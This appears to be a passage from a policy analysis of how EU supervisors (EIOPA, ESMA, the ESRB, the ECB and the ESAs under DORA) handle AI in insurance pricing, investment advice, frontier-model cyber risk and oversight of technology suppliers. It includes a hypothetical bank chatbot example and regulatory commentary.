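EIOPA answered in a feedback statement, summarised in DLA Piper's *AI and insurance* (2025). It said that "should" was normal wording in its guidance and did not imply a binding obligation. An insurer's own finding that a system has a high impact does not make it high-risk under the AI Act. Insurers could also use their existing risk management and product approval procedures instead of building new ones.

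EIOPA made some concessions in the final text. It now expects "reasonable efforts" to remove bias rather than freedom from bias, and says that insurers "could" keep the records listed in the template. It did not exempt bought systems from its expectations on records, but it accepted other safeguards where the supplier withholds information.

EIOPA is right about the opinion's legal status, but Insurance Europe has a point about its content. For instance, Article 82 of Solvency II requires complete, accurate and appropriate data for calculating an insurer's reserves. EIOPA cites it to support a similar standard for the data used to train and test AI systems in general. According to DLA Piper, EIOPA also considers its principles relevant to firms that are not subject to all the laws it cites. These expectations may be sensible, but a supervisor would need a stronger legal basis to penalise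 a firm for not meeting them.

### Is a traditional pricing model AI?

Many insurers set prices with generalised linear models (GLMs), which actuaries have used for decades. Experts choose the factors and the form of an equation, and a computer estimates the weight of each factor from past claims. DAV (2026), the German actuaries' association, illustrated this with an invented motor insurance model:

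log(μ) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × mileage + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × vehicle class

Here μ is the expected frequency of claims. The equation gives its logarithm, so each factor multiplies the expected frequency. Moving up one regional class multiplies expected claims by e^0.18, or about 1.20, for a driver of any age. A driver who is 20 years younger has about 65% more expected claims, other things being equal. DAV compared this model with a neural network on the same data. The network's estimates rose and fell irregularly with age, and nobody could read the reasons directly from its parameters.

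The AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to AI systems, so a health insurer that prices with a generalised linear model (GLM) avoids them if the model does not count as AI. The Commission set out an exclusion for regression methods in its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, on the ground that the systems concerned do not go beyond "basic data processing", and the Parliament repeated it in its 2025 resolution. The European actuaries' association (AAE, 2026) reads this as excluding GLMs. DAV, the German actuaries' association, also wants GLMs excluded but sees a grey area, because the guidelines do not mention GLMs as a class and call for case-by-case assessment.

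DAV argued that a GLM has no autonomy, does not adapt once in use and does not infer in the AI Act's sense. The point about adaptation is weak because, under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to. Many neural networks also stay fixed between updates.

DAV's better argument is the policy one, that insurers lose a reason to choose transparent models if those models carry the same duties as opaque ones. But the AI Act's list of high-risk systems is based on what a system is for, and a GLM can overcharge or exclude sick people as effectively as a neural network can.

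In the opinion, EIOPA adopted the AI Act's definition of an AI system and quoted the Commission's guidelines on it. It added that insurance law requires adequate governance of mathematical models whether or not they count as AI. That classification therefore matters less to a motor insurer than to a health insurer, whose AI systems for pricing and risk assessment are high-risk under the AI Act.

EIOPA later sided with the actuaries. EIOPA's *Letter to EU institutions on AI Act and EU Insurance legislation* (2026), published in April, proposed two amendments. One would have let the three ESAs contribute to guidelines on applying the AI Act in finance. The other would have removed life and health pricing systems from the high-risk list if they relied "solely" on GLMs, or on the related but more flexible generalised additive models (GAMs), under human supervision. The word "solely" could exclude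 systems that use machine learning to fine-tune a GLM, an approach EIOPA suggested in its opinion.

The question was still open on 10 July, two days after the Digital Omnibus was signed, when EIOPA published a further letter to the Commission, *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026). On 14 July, Hadjistyllis wrote for the AAE in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) that the Commission's guidelines, then in draft, would determine whether the AI Act covered life and health pricing models.

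### Generative AI and further guidance

EIOPA (2026) reported on 2 February that nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers it surveyed in 25 countries were already using generative AI. The respondents account for an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to iason's *Regulatory/Supervisory Pills* (2026). EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) shows that most insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so the two-thirds figure overstates how far they rely on the technology.

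A further 23% planned to adopt generative AI within three years, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). About 64% of the uses were internal, such as analysing documents and helping programmers, and 36% involved customers.

Insurance Europe had warned in 2025 that strict explainability requirements could keep insurers from using large language models. It also pointed out that insurers cannot measure accuracy in the usual way when a model answers the same question differently each time. EIOPA's opinion lets insurers compensate for these problems with human oversight and other safeguards, but only where they have no suitable alternative. An insurer that uses a language model to sort claims may therefore have to show why a simpler system would not be suitable.

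EIOPA plans to examine how national supervisors oversee AI in insurance from August 2027, two years after the opinion. It also intends to analyse specific AI systems or problems in more detail and issue further guidance where appropriate, but the opinion does not say which ones. Personalised pricing would be an obvious candidate. Lehtmets writes, in an account of EIOPA's latest report on the IDD, that the Dutch markets authority found almost half of non-life insurers earned higher margins on loyal customers than on newer ones.

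## ESMA's 2024 statement on AI in investment services and the 2026 joint statement on frontier models

ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) is a seven-page public statement that gives guidance to investment firms and to banks that provide investment services. ESMA published it on 30 May 2024, fourteen months before EIOPA published its opinion. It covers services to retail clients, such as investment advice and portfolio management. The AI Act does not list the use of AI in these services as high-risk, so MiFID II is the main law that applies to it.

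Firms were already using or exploring AI to answer clients' questions, prepare recommendations, monitor portfolios, detect fraud and draft advertisements. ESMA worried that staff and clients would rely too much on AI, that nobody at the firm would understand how it reached its results, and that it would invent facts. ESMA cited a 2023 estimate that about 19.5% of ChatGPT's responses contained invented content. The model behind that estimate is now long out of date, but ESMA's expectations do not depend on the figure.

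### How ESMA applied MiFID II to AI

MiFID II governs what a firm does for its clients, whatever tools it uses. ESMA therefore started from the duty to act in clients' best interests, which applies equally when software does an adviser's work. The firm's management body remains responsible for decisions that AI makes, and its members must have an appropriate understanding of how the firm uses AI and oversee that use.

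Firms should be open about the role of AI in investment decisions, and what they tell clients about it must be clear, fair and not misleading. They should also tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot. The AI Act has also required this chatbot disclosure since August 2026.

ESMA said that the data a firm feeds into an AI system should be relevant, sufficient and representative, whether the firm collected or bought them. For systems bought from a supplier, it pointed to MiFID II's rules on outsourcing critical and important functions, which require the firm to choose the supplier carefully and keep control of the work.

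MiFID II also requires the staff who inform clients about products to be competent. ESMA applied this requirement to chatbots by holding their output to the same standard of quality. Firms should check that information is accurate before it goes into the system, and carry out frequent enough reviews of what clients received.

Suitability matters most where AI helps give advice or manage a portfolio. A recommendation has to fit the client's financial situation, knowledge and experience, and investment objectives, including risk tolerance and any preference for sustainable investments. ESMA wanted firms to test their algorithms for accuracy and fairness, and to run periodic stress tests for extreme markets. It also wanted them to keep records of how the AI reaches decisions, which data and algorithms it uses, any changes made, and any client complaints.

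Some of these expectations follow from MiFID II more closely than others. Suitability is an explicit duty in the directive, whereas periodic stress tests of AI are ESMA's view of what a diligent firm would do. ESMA cited no individual articles of MiFID II, so readers have to work out for themselves which expectations are explicit duties and which are ESMA's view. EIOPA was more careful about this distinction in its opinion.

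ESMA's expectations also cover staff use of public chatbots, such as ChatGPT, with or without senior management's knowledge. If an adviser pastes a client's finances into a public chatbot and asks it to pick a fund, personal data leave the firm, nobody has tested the tool for this purpose, and the firm has no record of the exchange. The client sees only the adviser's recommendation. ESMA told firms to have measures to control such use but did not specify them. Blocking the websites on office computers is an obvious start, but advisers could still use their own phones.

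### An example: a chatbot that recommends a fund

A hypothetical bank wants to give fund advice through a chatbot that runs on an outside supplier's language model. The board decides which funds the chatbot may recommend. Staff examine the supplier's security and find out how much notice it gives before changing the model. They then test the chatbot on several hundred imaginary clients, some in a simulated market crash.

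In the tests, the model sometimes misstates a fund's charges. On an investment of €40,000, stating a yearly charge of 1.2% as 0.2% would hide €400 a year. The bank therefore makes the chatbot take all charges from a product database that staff have checked.

A chatbot tells a client that it is an AI system and asks about her finances, experience, goals and attitude to losses. She has €40,000, has only used savings accounts, and wants to buy a flat in two years. She also asks for good growth, and the model picks a global share fund. If shares fell by a third just before she needed the money, she would have about €26,700 left.

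She never sees this recommendation, because a separate program with fixed rules checks every recommendation against the client's answers and rejects share funds for anyone who needs the money within five years. The chatbot suggests a fund that holds short-term debt instead. ESMA did not require a second program, but it helps because a language model can give too much weight to one phrase in a conversation, and a fixed rule is easy to test. For automated advice in general, ESMA referred firms to its existing suitability guidelines, which have more legal weight than the statement.

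Each week, staff read a sample of conversations. They find that the chatbot told this client the debt fund was "guaranteed", although the fund can lose value. The earlier check missed this because it covered only the choice of fund, not the wording. The bank corrects the chatbot's instructions, searches for other clients who received the same false assurance, and contacts them.

The bank keeps the conversation, the rejected recommendation, the model version, the instructions and the product data from that day. If the client complains a year later, staff can see what happened. They may not be able to reproduce it because the supplier may have withdrawn that model version, so the stored conversation is the best evidence.

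### Limits of the statement and ESMA's later research

ESMA called the statement "initial guidance" and encouraged firms to take difficult questions to their supervisors. The statement created no new rules, so the bank in the example would risk a penalty only for breaching MiFID II itself, for instance by misleading the client about the guarantee. ESMA also left much to judgement. It wanted "sufficiently frequent" checks after advice but did not say how often, or how many errors a firm may tolerate.

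The statement covers only retail services, so it excludes advice to professional investors and trading on a firm's own account. It also excludes the management of the fund that the chatbot recommends, even if the fund manager uses AI to choose every share. Other EU laws govern fund management.

In its 2024 press release, ESMA said that it and the national authorities would keep monitoring AI to decide whether they needed to do more. It looked at fund managers first. ESMA's *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), published on 25 February, examined how funds use AI and how much they invest in AI companies. Only a few funds appeared to use AI-based investment strategies, while funds' holdings in AI-related companies were growing, according to the summary in ESMA's *Webinar on artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025). The finding on investment strategies relied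 on funds' own assessments and disclosures, as Finadium's *ESMA examines AI reality vs. hype for EU investment funds* noted, so it would miss managers who use AI without advertising it.

ESMA then surveyed securities firms in the summer of 2025, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2026). One question was whether they had blocked employees from public chatbots, according to Linklaters' *EU securities authority launches AI survey*. The results, in ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), showed that some firms were using AI in core work such as portfolio management and algorithmic trading, but that uptake was uneven. A firm's size predicted its approach better than its line of business did, and small firms were behind. Firms used generative AI mostly to make operations more efficient.

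Forty-nine percent of firms used internal data to train or fine-tune models. Smaller firms relied more on public or licensed data. This makes ESMA's expectations on data quality harder for them to meet, because they know less about where the data came from and have fewer staff to check.

The survey drew responses from 728 firms in 19 countries, 395 of which described a total of 847 uses. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* calculated that 87% of these uses were internal. Internal uses can still affect clients, for example when a tool helps a human adviser choose a fund. ESMA asked each firm for no more than three main uses, so the figure cannot cover everything that large firms do.

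A French survey suggests that adoption is even wider in some markets. The French regulator worked with ESMA on the survey, which drew 100 responses. Of the respondents providing financial services, 90% used AI or planned to in the short term (AMF, 2026).

In an interview published in April 2026 in Insurance Journal's *Europe's Markets Watchdog Warns Cyber Threats Are Growing*, ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, said that AI models could speed up cyberattacks. ESMA had been contacting the firms it supervises directly to assess their defences.

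### The warning about frontier models

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March 2026 and "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. Its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) defines frontier models as advanced general-purpose models that can materially affect cyber attack or defence.

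Attackers break into computer systems through flaws in software. When a security researcher finds a flaw, the software company usually has 90 days to issue a fix, or patch, before the researcher makes the flaw public. Attackers used to need days or weeks of expert work to build a tool that exploits a flaw. The ESRB warned that frontier models can build one in minutes or hours and are likely to find many more flaws.

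Banks test patches before installing them, because a faulty patch can itself cause an outage. If many critical patches arrive at once, a bank must either cut back on testing or leave known flaws unpatched for longer. Because banks share software and suppliers, the same flaw may expose many of them on the same day.

Defenders can use frontier models too, but the ESRB expected attackers to gain more in the short to medium term because defenders have to keep their services running and comply with regulation while they adapt. The outcome depends partly on who gets the best models first. The ESRB noted that the leading developers are outside the EU and called for measures to give the EU and its member states timely access to new models. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that the EU had gained access to one.

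On the day the ESRB published its warning, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks the ECB supervises. She told them in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026) to submit an action plan by 31 October 2026. The plan had to cover faster patching, better monitoring and the risks from technology suppliers, as well as longer-term work such as replacing obsolete systems. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) connected the short-term priorities with "Mythos-class" models, a reference to Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

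Buch postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 to make time for this work. The ECB would also consider adjusting other supervisory work case by case. It intended to compare the banks' plans and share its conclusions with them.

### The joint statement of July 2026

The three ESAs also backed the warning on 7 July. In ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026), they urged firms to adapt their defences and said they were working with national supervisors to clarify what supervisors expect. They published the result on 31 July as a joint statement (JC 2026 25). The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the statement happened to come only days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were developing had caused cybersecurity incidents.

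The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) encourages firms to adjust their controls under three strategies. One is prevention, which starts with a complete, current list of the firm's systems, because a firm can't patch a server it doesn't know it has. The firm then removes unnecessary internet connections, limits each user's access and patches the riskiest systems first.

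Detection is needed because some attackers will get in anyway. An annual test leaves long gaps that an attacker with AI can exploit, so the ESAs want firms to move towards continuous scanning and to watch for unusual behaviour inside their networks. Management covers attacks that succeed. Firms should prepare for several systems failing at once and keep backups that the same attack cannot reach. Their boards should follow the risk continuously instead of waiting for periodic reports.

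To address the dilemma over patches, the ESAs suggest that firms consider automatic patching for high-risk systems, with automated tests and a way to undo failed patches. Automatic patching helps only once a patch exists. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

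The ESAs proposed no new legislation. They consider DORA and the AI Act a solid foundation, since DORA already requires firms to manage technology risk, test their systems, handle incidents and control their suppliers. EIOPA's 2025 opinion also used DORA, but mainly for the security of insurers' own AI systems, whereas the joint statement addresses risks to which firms that use no AI are equally exposed.

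The detailed measures are in an annex, which the ESAs describe as illustrative examples that add no requirements and are not a complete checklist. The ESAs are firmer in the main text, where they write that firms "should" set up governance for these risks "in all cases and without delay". They also encouraged firms and supervisors to use the statement as a basis for discussion (ESMA, 2026). A bank that ignores a measure in the annex breaks no rule by doing so, but its supervisor is likely to ask why.

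Proportionality is a harder problem here than in the ESAs' earlier work on AI. The ESAs let firms match their defences to their size, complexity and risk, as DORA does, and a small broker cannot pay for the security team of a large bank. But the ESRB had warned that the weakest link may affect the whole system's stability. An attacker who gets into a small firm may use its connections to reach larger ones. The ESAs partly allow for this by including a firm's interconnectedness among the factors to consider.

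The statement puts no new duties on AI developers either. *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, predicted that the statement would affect developers through their customers, who may ask them to respond to its specific points. A large bank has some influence over a supplier this way, but a small insurer has very little.

### How the ESAs oversee technology suppliers

DORA also lets the ESAs deal with some suppliers directly. Firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The ESAs collected these registers, then assessed which suppliers were critical, according to MFSA's *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025). They considered how far an outage would spread, how important the dependent firms were and how easily those firms could switch suppliers. CeFPro Connect reported that suppliers could respond before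 the final decision.

On 18 November 2025 the ESAs designated 19 critical third-party providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). The list also includes Bloomberg, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* described the absence of Cloudflare, whose failures affect much of the internet, as arguably notable. Oversight has been fully operational since January 2026, and ECB staff contribute to it, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

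One of the three ESAs acts as lead overseer for each provider. It can demand information, investigate, inspect the provider's premises and recommend changes. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) stresses that these recommendations are more than suggestions, because the provider has a legal duty to respond. Article 42 of DORA gives the provider 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it will not.

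Under Article 35, the lead overseer can fine a provider that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report on the action it has taken. It cannot fine a provider simply for rejecting a recommendation. The fine can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months, or about half a percent of a year's turnover in total.

If a provider leaves a serious risk unaddressed, competent authorities can, as a last resort, order the firms they supervise to suspend or end their use of the service. Using this power against a cloud company that runs the core systems of many banks could cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent.

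Many of the largest providers are American. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators' control over cloud providers could be limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. Under DORA, EU firms can keep using a critical provider from outside the EU only if it sets up a subsidiary in the EU within a year of designation. But the ESAs can inspect premises in the United States only if the provider consents and the US authorities do not object.

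After the warning on frontier models, the ESAs asked the relevant providers how they were dealing with the new threats. The ESAs used the answers to plan their oversight for 2027, when they intend to include AI-related risks in their examinations. They can also work with British supervisors, with whom they signed a cooperation agreement in January 2026.

### Whether AI developers will join the list

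ECB research published on 18 November 2026 gave a reason to extend the list. Firms that use AI for different tasks can still share a risk if they depend on the same few suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A failure at one AI developer could stop fraud checks at one bank and customer service at another.

Two weeks later, on 2 December, officials at a conference in Paris indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future. Marc Andries, who directs the ESAs' joint oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining the regime, but there was no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) also reported that DORA could eventually cover these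 companies. The ESAs could add them when they reassess the list using 2026 data, a step that IBM's *One year into DORA application* describes.

Dependence on AI developers is hard to measure because many banks use models through a cloud platform or another company's software. A count of direct contracts would attribute that dependence to the cloud company. The ESAs already oversee the largest cloud companies, so they can examine the computers these models run on, but they learn little from this about how a developer protects or changes its model.

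Designation would let them put those questions to the developer itself, but a European subsidiary might not have the answers if the engineers and training records are in California. The ESAs would also ask mainly about resilience, such as whether the service is secure and what happens when it fails. The bank in the earlier example would still have to make sure that its chatbot recommends suitable funds.
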